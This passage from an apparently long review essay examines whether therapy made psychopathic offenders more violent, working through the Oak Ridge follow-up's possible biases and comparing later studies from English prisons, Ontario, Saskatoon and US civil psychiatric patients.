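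Like most studies in this field, the follow-up is open to what Hecht and colleagues call *selection effects*, differences that existed between the groups before treatment began. Courts and officials had reasons for sending some men to Oak Ridge and others to prison. Matching the men on age, criminal history and index offence would not remove any differences in mental illness, drinking, childhood or family support.

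A hidden difference between the groups would have to be large to explain the rise by itself. Suppose that 90% of psychopathic men with some unmeasured trait are violent again, compared with 40% of those without it. If treatment had no effect, 74% of the treated men and only 30% of the untreated men would need to have the trait to produce the reoffending rates of 77% and 55%. Two groups with similar ages, offences and records might differ that much in something so closely connected with violence, but it would be surprising.

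Selection would also have to explain why the treated non-psychopathic men did better than their comparisons. If Oak Ridge had simply received more dangerous men than the prisons did, both the psychopathic and the non-psychopathic treated men should have done worse.

Several other possible biases would make the treated men look worse whether or not they were psychopathic, so they also cannot explain a rise in one group and a fall in the other. Hospital records may have revealed violence by former patients that would have gone unnoticed in former prisoners, and the police may have watched former patients more closely. The two-year minimum may have excluded men who improved quickly and left. However, patients could not drop out, so the study avoided the usual problem of losing the least cooperative ones.

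A bias of this kind could still have distorted the size of both effects. If it added 10 points to the violent reoffending rate of all treated men, the true effects would be a rise of 12 points for the psychopathic men and a fall of 27 points for the others. The bias would have to add 22 points to explain the whole rise among the psychopathic men. But only 22% of the treated non-psychopathic men reoffended violently, so their true rate would then be zero, which is not believable for a hundred or so men leaving a maximum-security hospital. A bias that affected all the treated men equally may therefore account for part of the rise, but almost certainly not all of it.

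### Flaws that could produce opposite effects

A more serious worry is that selection worked differently for the two kinds of men. Many of the non-psychopathic patients may have committed one terrible offence while psychotic, and may have been less likely to repeat it than a prisoner with the same offence on his record. A psychopathic man may have been sent to a maximum-security hospital because a court or prison considered him unusually dangerous. These differences would lower the reoffending rate among treated non-psychopathic men and raise it among treated psychopathic men, even if the therapy did nothing. This is a plausible guess about how courts and prisons behaved, and matching on age, offence and criminal record would only partly correct the resulting bias.

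Another weakness of the matching is that the researchers did not match the men on psychopathy. They could have paired a treated man who scored 33 with an untreated man who scored 21, and dividing the sample at 25 would then have separated the pair. As a result, the treated and untreated psychopathic groups might differ in age or criminal history despite the matching. The treated men might also have higher average psychopathy scores, in which case some increase in violence would be unsurprising, because men with higher scores reoffend more.

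Decisions about release could also have affected the psychopathic men and the other patients differently. A prisoner eventually reaches the end of his sentence, but a hospital can often keep a patient until he seems safe. If the staff are good judges of safety, the men they release will reoffend less than similar prisoners, even if the therapy did nothing. The staff may have been poor judges of the psychopathic men, who behaved worse than the other patients but were just as likely to receive favourable recommendations and positions of trust. Careful release could then explain the fall in violence among the other men but not the rise among the psychopathic men, because failing to pick out the safest of them would leave their rate about the same.

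The way the raters scored the men could also have produced the opposite effects. Among the treated men, the rate of violent reoffending was 55 points higher in the psychopathic group than in the other group (77% against 22%). Among the untreated men, it was only 16 points higher (55% against 39%). The difference between these gaps is the same 39 points as before. In other words, the PCL-R predicted violence much better among treated men than among untreated men.

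Less accurate scores for the untreated men would produce this pattern. The treated men had spent at least two years in the hospital, so their files were probably thicker, and the raters may have had much more information about them if they read the whole file. Raters with little information about the untreated men would class some psychopathic men as ordinary offenders and some ordinary offenders as psychopathic. Among the untreated men, the psychopathic group's violent reoffending rate would then fall towards the average, and the other group's rate would rise towards it. The treatment would seem to have harmed psychopathic men and helped the others even if it had affected neither group.

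But rating errors could explain the whole result only if there were very many of them. Suppose that treatment had no effect, that 77% of truly psychopathic men and 22% of the others were violent again in both groups, and that the raters made no mistakes about the treated men. To produce the untreated men's rates of 55% and 39%, the raters would have to have misclassified 40% of the untreated men they classed as psychopathic and about 31% of those they classed as not psychopathic, or roughly 49 of the 146 men. Larsen, who is very critical of how clinicians use the PCL-R, accepts that different clinicians tend to give the same patient similar scores. Two raters can agree about a thin file and both be wrong, but a third of the men would be a large share to misclassify.

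If there were half as many mistakes, the corrected violent reoffending rate for untreated psychopathic men would be about 60%, and the rise would shrink from 22 points to 17. Scoring errors, a somewhat more dangerous treated group and chance could together account for the whole rise. However, all three would have to have inflated it, whereas a programme that gave people delirium-inducing drugs and locked them in a room together for days could plausibly have done real harm without much coincidence.

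### Should the results have allowed for discipline?

Psychopathic patients were significantly more likely than other patients to go to the STU's disciplinary programme and to spend time in seclusion for disruptive or violent behaviour. Men with more such discipline on their records were also more likely to reoffend. Skeem and colleagues note that apparently nobody has tested whether the therapy programme's effect remains after adjusting statistically for discipline.

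It isn't obvious that researchers should adjust for discipline. It may only have reflected which men were already the most dangerous. If so, adjusting for it would make the comparison fairer, but only if the researchers had an equivalent measure for the untreated men. Prison punishment records are not equivalent, because the programme disciplined men for things that prisons didn't punish, such as a non-caring attitude or failing to sit still on a hard floor.

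Alternatively, discipline may have made the men more violent. If so, it was one way the programme did harm, and adjusting for it would remove some of the harm the researchers were trying to measure. Similarly, a study of whether a sleeping pill causes falls should not adjust for dizziness if the pill causes the dizziness.

The missing adjustment therefore only slightly weakens the claim that the programme as a whole raised violence, but it is a much more serious problem for the claim that the therapy did. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the men who were in trouble may have received less treatment, so a psychopathic patient who spent months under punishment may have had a very different two years from a cooperative patient on the same ward. According to Science News, the psychopathic men became more hostile as their punishments accumulated. This is consistent with punishment making them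 worse, but hostile men also get punished more.

Larsen also considers the study compromised by the mistreatment that the former patients' lawsuit exposed. But mistreatment doesn't make the count of later offences wrong, and if anything it makes a harmful effect easier to believe. It does limit the result to men who went through this particular programme. Larsen's stronger objection is that the published data lack the psychological profiles of the men who reoffended and the details of what each of them went through. The increase might have occurred only among men with some particular trait, not among psychopathic men in general.

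Larsen also complains that nobody has seriously re-evaluated the study since the mistreatment became public. Someone with the original records could use the men's exact scores instead of the cut-off of 25, compare men with the same psychiatric diagnosis, and check whether those who spent the most time under punishment became the most violent. But splitting the 46 treated psychopathic men into more and less punished halves would leave only 23 in each, and even a 25-percentage-point difference in violent reoffending between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

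## Has any other programme made psychopathic offenders worse?

The Oak Ridge records can't show whether therapy in general harms psychopathic offenders, so we need evidence from other programmes. People who believe it does harm them usually cite three studies, from English prisons, an Ontario prison and a hospital in Saskatoon. Only the English study had an untreated group, and its result is strange enough to doubt. The Ontario result disappeared when one of the original researchers checked it using better police data, and the Saskatoon study didn't measure harm. So nobody has convincingly shown that an ordinary programme makes psychopathic adults more dangerous. The evidence that treatment makes them safer is also weak, and some supporters of treatment overstate it.

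### Short courses in English prisons

In 2000, Hare and three colleagues reported on 278 men in seven English prisons. Each man had a PCL-R score from his admission. The researchers compared convictions over two years between men who took short courses in anger management and social skills and men who didn't. This is the other of the two controlled studies that Skeem and colleagues could find in 2002.

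A man's total PCL-R score made no difference to how the courses affected him. The researchers then divided the men by Factor 1 score alone, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits. Among the high scorers, 86% of the treated men reoffended, compared with 59% of the untreated men. Hare and colleagues suggested that such courses may teach manipulative men to exploit people better.

The gap of 27 percentage points is larger than the one at Oak Ridge and probably isn't due to chance alone. Even with only 25 men in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 51 points. But the researchers found the gap on their second way of dividing the sample, after finding nothing when they used the total score, and trying several divisions makes a large gap more likely to turn up. The men's average PCL-R score was 17, so many of those who scored high on Factor 1 were probably not psychopathic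 by any of the usual cut-offs.

The same pattern appeared for the prisons' education and job-training classes, which Skeem and colleagues point out are unlikely places to learn manipulation. The men who signed up for these classes were probably different to begin with. For example, manipulative men with long records might take every course on offer to impress a parole board, while manipulative men with short sentences don't bother. Reoffending would then be higher among the men who took courses, even if the courses had no effect.

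The harm could be real. Any certificate may have helped a charming man get out earlier or with less supervision, or he may have met worse company in the classroom than on the wing. Neither would mean that he had learned to manipulate people, and without random assignment the researchers couldn't tell either effect apart from selection.

The English result also differs from the Oak Ridge result in two ways. At Oak Ridge, general reoffending among psychopathic men stayed about the same and only violence rose, whereas the English figures are for reconviction in general. The Oak Ridge programme also seemed to help non-psychopathic men, while the English courses did not. Larsen notes that nobody has replicated the English finding, and cites a 2016 study by Burt, Olver and Wong in which Factor 1 traits were associated with good outcomes after treatment.

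### The well-behaved sex offenders

Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, reasonably expected that men who behaved well in treatment would do better on parole and reoffend less. They studied 283 sex offenders in a group relapse-prevention programme and rated each man's conduct in sessions, his homework, his motivation and how much he seemed to have changed. Olver, in *Treatment of psychopathic offenders*, places the programme at Warkworth, a medium-security prison in Ontario, though other reviewers call it the Kingston study.

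Seto and Barbaree grouped the men by PCL-R score (higher or lower) and by behaviour (better or worse). The men with higher scores and better behaviour were roughly four or five times as likely as the rest to commit a serious new offence, depending on the account of the study. The researchers reasoned that these men were skilled manipulators who had charmed the therapists and then used the same skill to get access to victims.

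The result drew attention because the programme was fairly conventional and the finding recalled Oak Ridge. But all the men had been treated, so the study could not show that treatment made anyone worse. The most manipulative men might have already been the most dangerous when they arrived, and also have handed in the best homework. The PCL-R cutoff was also only 15, so the higher-scoring group included many men who were not psychopathic.

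The finding didn't hold when Barbaree went back to the same sample in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), with a longer follow-up and fuller records from the national police database. Among the higher scorers, 34% of those who had behaved well in treatment and 30% of those who had behaved badly had reoffended violently, according to Olver. PCL-R scores still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment didn't. Barbaree found that the extra years didn't explain the change. The earlier records had been incomplete in a way that exaggerated the differences between the groups. Larsen describes the 1999 study as retracted, but Barbaree published a follow-up that failed to confirm it, not a retraction.

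Langton, Barbaree and colleagues then enlarged the sample to 418 men, followed them for more than five years on average, and used the stricter cut-off of 25 (*Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, 2006). In the sample as a whole, ratings of response to treatment did not predict sexual or other serious reoffending. Among the men who scored 25 or more, those who had responded badly committed new sexual offences sooner, the reverse of what Seto and Barbaree had found.

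Olver goes too far in concluding from this that the programme reduced reoffending among the psychopathic men who did well in it. There was still no untreated group, and when Langton and colleagues left out the men who never finished treatment, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The safest reading of the three papers is that good behaviour in treatment is of very little use for predicting what a psychopathic man will do afterwards. That is a problem for parole boards, but it isn't evidence that treatment does harm.

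### Slow progress in Saskatoon

The Saskatoon hospital opened its therapeutic community in 1980. It was more structured than the one at Oak Ridge, and professional staff supervised it. Ogloff, Wong and Greenwood (1990) scored 80 of its patients on the checklist, then used the discharge summaries to rate each man's motivation and improvement from 1 (none) to 4 (substantial).

The psychopathic patients, defined here as those who scored 27 or more, averaged 1.3 for improvement, compared with 2.3 for patients who scored 17 or less. Their motivation was also lower (1.6 against 2.8). They received less than half as much treatment, staying for an average of 104 days compared with 242 for the low scorers.

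This doesn't support the Oak Ridge result, because the lowest score on the scale meant no improvement. A man who left the hospital worse than he arrived would have scored the same as one who hadn't changed.

The Saskatoon study does support the much more modest claim that psychopathic men are hard to treat, as does later research. Olver and two colleagues pooled studies of offender programmes and found that a diagnosis of psychopathy was associated with a 30% increase in dropout. In a later programme at Saskatoon for 152 violent men, those with higher PCL-R scores changed less, and the most callous and unemotional men changed least. Psychopathic patients also form weaker bonds with their therapists. Some threaten people, and others charm staff into arguing with colleagues on their behalf.

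### Salekin against Harris and Rice

The best-known evidence that treatment helps is Salekin's 2002 meta-analysis, which found success rates of 62% for treated patients and 20% for control groups. Olver reports the figures by type of treatment, which are more informative. Of the 42 studies, 17 were of psychoanalytic therapy, which had a success rate of 59%. Five were of cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change the thinking that leads them into trouble, and its rate was 62%. The eight studies of therapeutic communities averaged only 25%, hardly better than no treatment. According to Larsen, the Oak Ridge follow-up was the only one of the 42 studies to report that patients got worse.

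These rates are weak evidence. Only eight of the 42 studies had an untreated control group, so comparing 62% with 20% mostly means comparing different studies. If one team counts a treated patient as a success because he seems less hostile, and another counts untreated patients as successes only if they stay out of prison, the treated patients will look better even if the therapy did nothing. Some researchers in Salekin's review counted arrests, while others counted a patient's becoming "less sociopathic", feeling more anxious or having a greater capacity for guilt. Only four of the studies used the PCL-R. Some were reports on a single patient, although leaving out those reports lowered the average only to 60%.

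Harris and Rice made several of these criticisms in 2006, and they were right about the quality of the evidence. But they went further, arguing that psychopathic people have no deficit for therapy to repair. In their view, these people are following "an evolutionarily viable life strategy" of lying, cheating and manipulating, and the sensible course is to manage them. They also wrote that some treatments that help other offenders make psychopathic ones more dangerous, stressing their own result from Oak Ridge as evidence.

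The evolutionary theory would explain why treatment fails, if it does, but it isn't evidence that treatment fails. Nor does it clearly predict failure. Someone who cheats because he benefits from it might stop if a programme gave him better ways to get what he wants, or made cheating more likely to leave him worse off.

Harris and Rice had shown that the studies Salekin reviewed were too weak to prove that treatment works, and studies that weak can't prove that it doesn't work either. In a 2004 review, D'Silva and colleagues found no adequate study of whether treatment makes psychopathic people worse, and they called it a "logical error" to conclude from this literature that such people are untreatable.

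Salekin returned to the subject in 2010 with Worley and Grimes. This time they included only studies with a proper measure of psychopathy and an outcome relevant to courts and prisons, which left eight studies of adults and five of children and adolescents. The effects were mostly small, and the young people generally benefited more than the adults. These modest results are easier to believe than the earlier 62% success rate.

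### More therapy and less violence among civil patients

Skeem and colleagues used data on a different population, 871 patients aged 18 to 40 who had been discharged from psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania, Missouri and Massachusetts. Most had been in hospital voluntarily, and about two in five were women. Interviewers tried to see each patient every ten weeks for a year, asked a friend or relative the same questions, and checked arrest records. This picked up a good deal of violence that never led to a conviction.

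The researchers measured psychopathy with a 12-item screening version of the checklist, scored from 0 to 24. Of the patients, 195 scored at least 13, which counted as potentially psychopathic, and 72 of those scored 18 or more, which counted as psychopathic. The treatment was whatever the patients happened to get, usually talking therapy with or without medication.

The main comparison was between patients who attended at least seven sessions in the ten weeks after leaving hospital and those who attended six or fewer. Among the potentially psychopathic patients, 6% of those who attended more sessions were violent in the following ten weeks, compared with 23% of those who attended fewer. Among the fully psychopathic patients, the figures were 8% and 24%.

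These differences are large, but the groups were small. The 6% is two people out of about 34, the 8% must be about one out of 12, and the 24% about eight out of 33. By the last interview the difference among potentially psychopathic patients had vanished, and 12% of those who attended more sessions were violent, compared with 11% of the others.

Calmer people may be more likely to keep their appointments, which could explain why patients who attended more sessions were less violent. Skeem and colleagues therefore used patients' education, employment, drug use and other characteristics to estimate each person's chance of attending seven or more sessions, known as a *propensity score*, and adjusted the comparison for it. Among the potentially psychopathic patients, the odds of violence were 4.8 times as high for those who attended fewer than seven sessions before the adjustment, and 3.6 times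 as high after it.

The researchers report that this result was still statistically significant. But their test statistic was 3.31, below the 3.84 needed on the usual two-sided test, so the result is significant only if one assumes in advance that treatment couldn't have increased violence. That is an awkward assumption, since the dispute is partly about whether treatment increases violence. The estimate of who would attend was also right for only 70% of patients, so it must have missed some of what keeps people in therapy.

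Patients who attended between one and six sessions were no less violent than those who attended none. A full course of therapy may work where a few sessions don't, or therapy may have had no effect and attending nearly every week may only have been a sign that a patient's life was in reasonable order.

The study is more useful as a check on the English result. Across the whole sample, neither the total psychopathy score nor the score for callous and manipulative traits significantly changed the association between treatment and violence. If therapy generally taught manipulative people to do more harm, some sign of it should have appeared among more than 600 patients. But the test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a modest effect, and the patients were mostly people with depression, addictions or psychosis, not men leaving prison.

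### Saskatoon again

The closest thing to a repeat of the Oak Ridge comparison is a small study in which Wong and colleagues (2012) matched 32 psychopathic men who had completed a programme for violent offenders at the psychiatric prison hospital in Saskatoon with 32 untreated psychopathic men of similar age, criminal history and estimated risk. The two groups were about equally likely to reoffend, had about as many new convictions and took about as long to get them. However, the treated men's sentences added up to a little over half as much time, which Olver takes as persuasive evidence that their new crimes were less serious.

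The treated men's shorter sentences may mean that their new crimes were less serious, since judges do give longer sentences for worse crimes. But sentence length was one of several outcomes, and the only one that clearly favoured treatment. The equal reoffending rates are not very reassuring either. With 32 men in each group and about half of them reoffending, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 24 percentage points either way, so the results do not rule out a rise as large as the 22 points at Oak Ridge.

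Other studies from the Canadian federal prison service compare treated men with each other. In one group of 156 sex offenders treated at Saskatoon, 73% of the psychopathic men finished the programme, and those who finished reoffended violently at a rate about a third lower than those who dropped out. The psychopathic men who changed most during treatment, measured on a scale of risk factors such as attitudes and deviant sexual interests, were less likely to be violent later. Sewall and Olver (2019) enlarged the group to 302 men and, as Larsen reports, concluded that psychopathic men had benefited as much as the others. In a group of 152 violent men with an average PCL-R score of 26, each point of improvement on a similar scale was associated with a 10% lower risk of a new violent offence at any given time.

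None of these comparisons has an untreated group, so the men who improved might have done so without treatment. But the results count against a simple version of the manipulation theory. If psychopathic men mainly learned from treatment how to fool people, those who seemed to gain most should have been the most dangerous afterwards.

In a study of 99 high-risk sex offenders in Kingston, psychopathic men whom staff judged to have made good progress reoffended just as much as the other psychopathic men. Staff also judged whether each man's risk had fallen by the end of treatment, which predicted reoffending somewhat better. Of the 20 psychopathic men whose risk they thought had fallen, 30% were violent again, compared with 50% of the 22 others. With such small groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

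### Treating the behaviour and managing the personality

The programmes in these Canadian studies follow the *risk-need-responsivity* model rather than trying to give psychopathic men empathy. Staff give the most treatment to the men most likely to reoffend, work on changeable causes of crime, such as drug use and violent friends, and adapt their methods to the men they are treating.

Wong has applied this to psychopathy in a two-component model. Staff treat the problems linked to Factor 2 (the impulsive, antisocial way of life), because these predict reoffending better and tend to decline with age. They only try to contain the Factor 1 traits, by agreeing on rules, comparing notes and not letting a patient play them off against each other. Olver thinks trying to make these men warm and considerate would probably fail, and sees little evidence that it would reduce violence even if it worked.

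Even the most optimistic researchers in this area have mostly abandoned what Barker hoped to do at Oak Ridge. An intensive programme in a Canadian prison also provides far less treatment than Oak Ridge did, between 450 and 500 hours over eight or nine months. At Oak Ridge, where treatment typically took 80 hours a week, a patient would have had that much in about six weeks.

Success in these programmes would therefore mean fewer or less serious crimes, not a change of character. Hare and two colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was no evidence that treatment changes the personality of psychopathic people, but this did not really contradict the researchers at Saskatoon. A prison service would have good reason to be pleased if a man stopped assaulting people, even if he remained cold and deceitful.

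### Where the question stands now

This table lists the few studies that had some kind of comparison group. It leaves out those that compared treated people only with each other.

| Study | Compared with | Result for people high in psychopathic traits |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1992 | Matched untreated men | More violence with treatment |
| English prisons, 2000 | Men who didn't take the courses | No effect by total score; more reoffending among treated men high on Factor 1 |
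| Skeem and colleagues, 2002 | Patients with few or no sessions | Less violence with more sessions, at least at first |
| Saskatoon, 2012 | Matched untreated men | Similar reoffending, shorter new sentences |

None of the studies in the table randomly assigned treatment. Reviewers who accept the same evidence differ in how optimistically they describe it. Abracen, Looman and Langton (2008), in *Treatment of Sexual Offenders with Psychopathic Traits*, wrote that most research does not support the popular belief that psychopathic offenders don't respond to treatment, and recommended intensive cognitive behavioural programmes that last many months. A decade later, Hecht and colleagues found no compelling support for any specific treatment, although they thought several approaches were promising. Both can be right, because the evidence may not settle whether treatment works.

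Olver, who co-wrote several of the Saskatoon studies, goes a little further than either. He sees no evidence that "appropriate" programmes make psychopathic offenders worse and some evidence that they help. If reviewers called a programme inappropriate because it did harm, this claim could never be proved false. But they have much better grounds than the result for calling Oak Ridge inappropriate, such as the drugs, the coercion and the absence of staff.

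More recent research hasn't changed this picture much. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, write that most current approaches to preventing violence and drug misuse don't address psychopathy, and the encouraging evidence they cite comes from programmes for young people. In Germany, Voulgaris, Briken and Stück (2024), in *How psychopathy is associated with the level and change of impulsivity*, measured impulsivity in imprisoned men before treatment and again after an average of 19 months, and related the change to PCL-R scores. They did the same for hostility in *The interplay of aggression and psychopathy in a correctional treatment setting* (2024). Such studies may show which men change in prison, but they can't show whether treatment caused the change. In the impulsivity study, only 168 of the 370 men had a second rating.

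Researchers have also become less likely to treat psychopathic offenders as all alike. *Sexual offender treatment outcomes among psychopathy subtypes* (2018) divided 86 high-scoring sex offenders into a "classic" and an "aggressive" type. The two types completed treatment equally often and changed about as much, but the aggressive men later committed more violence, and more of them had a serious mental illness or cognitive disability. An average for all high scorers could therefore hide that a programme helps some of them and harms others.

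Programmes for other offenders have sometimes had harmful results too. Lösel, Link and Carl (2026), in *Social‐Therapeutic Custodial Treatment of Individuals Who Committed Sexual Offences*, note that treating sex offenders in prison has often had little or no effect, and has sometimes been associated with more reoffending. They suggest fairly ordinary possible causes, such as programmes that are too short and standardised, or that run in isolation from the rest of the prison. If other offenders sometimes do worse after a poor programme, psychopathy may not be needed to explain a bad result among psychopathic men.

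### How one result became a reason to refuse treatment

Pessimism about treating psychopathy is much older than the Oak Ridge follow-up. In 1978, Suedfeld and Landon joked that the chapter on treatment should be the shortest in any book on psychopathy, since one sentence saying that nothing had worked would do. Rice and colleagues added the possibility of harm in 1992. A harmful treatment gives a clinician a reason to turn a man away even when a place is free, whereas a useless one only takes a place that somebody else could have used.

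Rice and colleagues were fairly careful, concluding that the kind of therapeutic community they had studied was "the wrong program for serious psychopathic offenders". The claim became broader as others repeated it. Hare's popular book *Without Conscience* (1993) warned that therapy might make psychopathic people worse. By 1997 a group of clinicians was writing that behavioural science had nothing to offer anyone with a PCL-R score above 30. The 2003 edition of the PCL-R manual, from which clinicians learn to score the checklist, discussed the Oak Ridge study at length and barely mentioned Salekin's review. Two later reviewers, Polaschek and Daly, wrote that the study "slammed the lid shut" for many people on even attempting treatment.

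The result affected practice as well as opinion. D'Silva and colleagues regretted in 2004 that services were denying people treatment because they were supposedly untreatable or likely to get worse. Larsen describes how a score of 25 or more can still keep a prisoner out of a rehabilitation programme. In a 2014 survey of 90 Swedish forensic practitioners, respondents generally agreed that psychopathic people can't change. Polaschek and Skeem suggested in 2018 that so little research exists partly because people think the question has been answered. Turning psychopathic men away also prevents a prison from collecting data that might show it was wrong to exclude them.

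Larsen mainly objects that this puts far too much weight on one study of one abusive programme. He also criticises Harris and Rice for moving from a statistical result to a theory about what psychopathic people are, since the theory may not apply to everyone with a high PCL-R score. An average finding for high scorers is therefore a poor basis for telling a particular man that therapy will make him dangerous.

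Larsen then makes an ethical argument from two principles that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum proposed for experts who advise courts and prisons. They should tell the truth, which includes not claiming more than the science supports, and they should respect the person they are assessing. Larsen thinks that using a PCL-R score to declare someone untreatable breaks both principles. It also reverses the usual rule that the people most likely to reoffend should be treated first, and it may put the public at greater risk, since many of these men will eventually be released. In one British study that Chinchilla and colleagues cite, psychopathic people were 0.7% of the population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years.

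Larsen is right about the supposed harm, but he overstates the evidence of benefit. He calls the belief in untreatability "medically erroneous" and cites the civil patients, the 32 matched pairs and the 302 sex offenders against it. Those studies give some grounds for hope but are open to the same objections about selection and small numbers that he and others raise against Oak Ridge. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on them. A prison would need good evidence that treatment would harm a man or was bound to fail to justify refusing him any at all, and it has no such evidence.

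Some psychopathic men can frighten or exploit the other people in a therapy group, which is a better reason to keep them out of some programmes than the claim that therapy makes them worse. A prison with one group of twelve might reasonably decide that a man who bullies the other eleven should have his sessions alone, or with more staff in the room.

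## What could explain the rise in violence?

If the programme did make psychopathic men more violent, an explanation has to fit three results from the 1992 follow-up. Treated psychopathic men were more likely than untreated ones to commit violence, they were about as likely to reoffend at all, and the other patients became less violent. The last result is the hardest to explain, because most things in the STU that could have harmed psychopathic men also happened to the other patients.

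The cause must also have had a large effect. If 55 of every 100 psychopathic men would have been violent without the programme, only the other 45 could have become violent because of it. A rise to 77 means that about half of those 45 did. Even if the true rise was only ten points, more than a fifth of them did.

Five possible explanations make different predictions about which of the psychopathic men would have become most violent, so someone with the original records could partly test them.

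| Explanation | How the programme did harm | Why other patients could still improve | Who should have become most violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | It taught psychopathic men to exploit people | They used the same skills to get along with people | Men who did best in therapy |
| Peer reinforcement | Patients encouraged one another's antisocial conduct | Unclear, since they lived in the same groups | Men closest to other antisocial patients |
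| Anger | Coercion and humiliation left men angrier | Only if they had an easier time or reacted differently | Men who went through the harshest practices |
| Misplaced trust | Good performance won release for dangerous men | Staff judged their risk better | Men with the best reports |
| Punishment in place of therapy | Psychopathic men got more discipline and less help | They got more of the therapy | Men with the most discipline |

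### Did therapy teach them to manipulate people?

Rice and colleagues themselves proposed the skill explanation, as speculation. Larsen quotes their suggestion that a programme meant to make psychopathic men caring might instead "facilitate the manipulation and exploitation of others", and so lead to "novel ways to commit violent crime". On this view, all the patients learned roughly the same skills, such as how to tell what another man was feeling and how to talk about their own feelings. The psychopathic men then used these skills to take advantage of people, while the other patients used them to get along with people. This would explain both the rise in violence among the psychopathic men and the fall among the others more neatly than any rival explanation does.

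Some later writers were less cautious. Skeem and colleagues quote Hare's 1993 warning that most therapy gives psychopathic people little more than new excuses and "new insights into human vulnerability". *Notes on Psychopathy* describes Harris and Rice's 2006 chapter as concluding that some therapies "merely made them more effective manipulators". But *Adult Criminals With Psychopathy*, a review of treatment research, found no good evidence that psychopathic criminals take advantage of treatment in this way.

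Testing this explanation directly would have required measuring each man's social skills when he arrived and again when he left. If the explanation is right, the psychopathic men's skills should have improved, and the men who improved most should have been the most violent later. Rice and colleagues couldn't check this because they worked from old hospital files and police records.

According to the files, men who had been disciplined more often were more likely to reoffend, whereas the skill explanation implies that the men who did best in the program should have been the most likely to reoffend. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since the men who were disciplined most often may have been the most dangerous from the start.

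The type of crime is a bigger problem for the idea that therapy made men better at exploiting people. If it had, we might expect more fraud and theft by deception, but fewer of the treated psychopathic men reoffended without violence. The published rates put all violent offences together, so they don't show how many required charm or deceit, and some, such as a punch in a bar, require neither. Barker expected men who learned to communicate to need violence less, and that seems just as true of men who communicate dishonestly. A skilled manipulator should also be better at avoiding arrest, which would lower his recorded offending.

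Some violence depends on manipulation. A man may have to win a woman's trust before she lets him into her flat, and a violent husband may talk his wife into staying. But the skill explanation could account for the whole rise only if about ten of the 46 treated psychopathic men committed offences like these and would otherwise have committed no violence.

The English prison study fits the skill explanation poorly too, since the same pattern appeared there after job training.

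### What psychopathic offenders can understand about others

The skill explanation also assumes that psychopathic patients had room to improve at telling what others thought and felt. If they were already good at this, months of practice might have added little.

In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) note that psychopathic people usually do well on tests of theory of mind. They then tested whether psychopathic offenders consider other people's perspectives without being asked to. In the task, a figure on a screen stands in a room with dots on two opposite walls.

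The figure faces one wall and can't see the other. If there are two dots in front of it and one behind, the participant sees three dots and the figure sees two. When people have to report what the figure sees, their own view interferes, and they are slower and make more mistakes. They are usually also slower to report that they themselves see three dots when the figure sees only two, as if they couldn't help noticing its point of view.

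The psychopathic offenders could report the figure's view when the task required it, but that view interfered less when they reported their own. Drayton and colleagues concluded that these offenders could take another person's perspective but didn't do so automatically. They suggested that this may help psychopathic people avoid thinking about how their behaviour affects others. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, interprets the result to mean that psychopathic people take another person's perspective when it helps them get something and otherwise ignore it.

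This interpretation assumes that the dot task measures what people notice about other minds, which some researchers dispute. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) found in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* that ordinary adults showed the same kind of interference just as strongly in conditions that didn't involve another person. Santos also co-wrote the study of psychopathic offenders. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* bases its conclusion on tests of adults, schoolchildren and children who had recently gained their sight. Psychopathic offenders may therefore differ from other people in how they direct their attention, rather than specifically in how they think about minds.

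In 2013, Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched clips of hands, including a hand being hurt, and while something similar happened to their own hands. When participants simply watched, the brain regions that responded to their own pain responded less strongly in the psychopathic group. When the researchers asked everyone to feel with the person in the clip, most of this difference disappeared.

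A review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, takes this as a sign that psychopathic people can represent what someone else is feeling but don't do it unless told to. It calls this reading somewhat speculative, because the evidence is entirely neural. The same brain region may be active when I burn my hand and when I watch you burn yours, even if I don't care that you were burned.

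*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that in most such experiments, people passively look at pictures while a machine records their reactions. A weak reaction could mean that a psychopathic person can't respond, wasn't paying attention to the emotional part of the picture, or didn't care to respond.

However, asking psychopathic offenders to empathize doesn't always work. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, tested 121 imprisoned men, of whom 37 scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. In healthy people, imagining how another person feels is a good way to produce empathy and concern, but imagining another person in pain didn't evoke empathy in the psychopathic men. This study had about twice as many highly psychopathic men as Meffert and colleagues had, so Meffert's more hopeful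 result isn't settled.

Psychopathic people may also have gaps in their ability to understand others. Deming and colleagues asked 94 imprisoned offenders to judge a person's emotion from a picture in which a shape covered the person's face. According to PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective*, psychopathy was linked to less brain activity only when the emotion was fear. Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, but the result fits older findings that psychopathic people have particular trouble with fear.

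Violent men whom researchers didn't select for psychopathy can also understand other people normally but share their feelings less. Winter, Spengler and colleagues (2017), in *Social cognition in aggressive offenders*, showed videos of people suffering to 29 men with a history of serious assault and 32 comparison men. The violent men responded with less empathy, especially the most aggressive of them, but their theory of mind was normal. If the other patients at Oak Ridge were like these men, they also had little to learn about understanding others, so learning it would not explain why they improved. But many had schizophrenia, which often makes it harder to understand others, so some may have had much more to learn.

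These experiments make it unlikely that the programme gave psychopathic men a basic ability they had lacked. But it could have taught them to use that ability more often, since they spent up to 80 hours a week observing and confronting one another. Nobody knows whether that would make them more manipulative. Drayton and colleagues suggest that ignoring other people's perspectives keeps psychopathic men from caring about the harm they do. If so, learning to notice those perspectives might make them less violent.

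The programme could also have taught skills that laboratory tasks don't measure. Even a patient who could already read other people's emotions might have learned how remorse sounds to a psychiatrist, which subjects make people feel guilty, or when to stay quiet. The laboratory tasks therefore provide weaker evidence against the skill explanation than the type of crime does, but there is also no direct evidence for that explanation.

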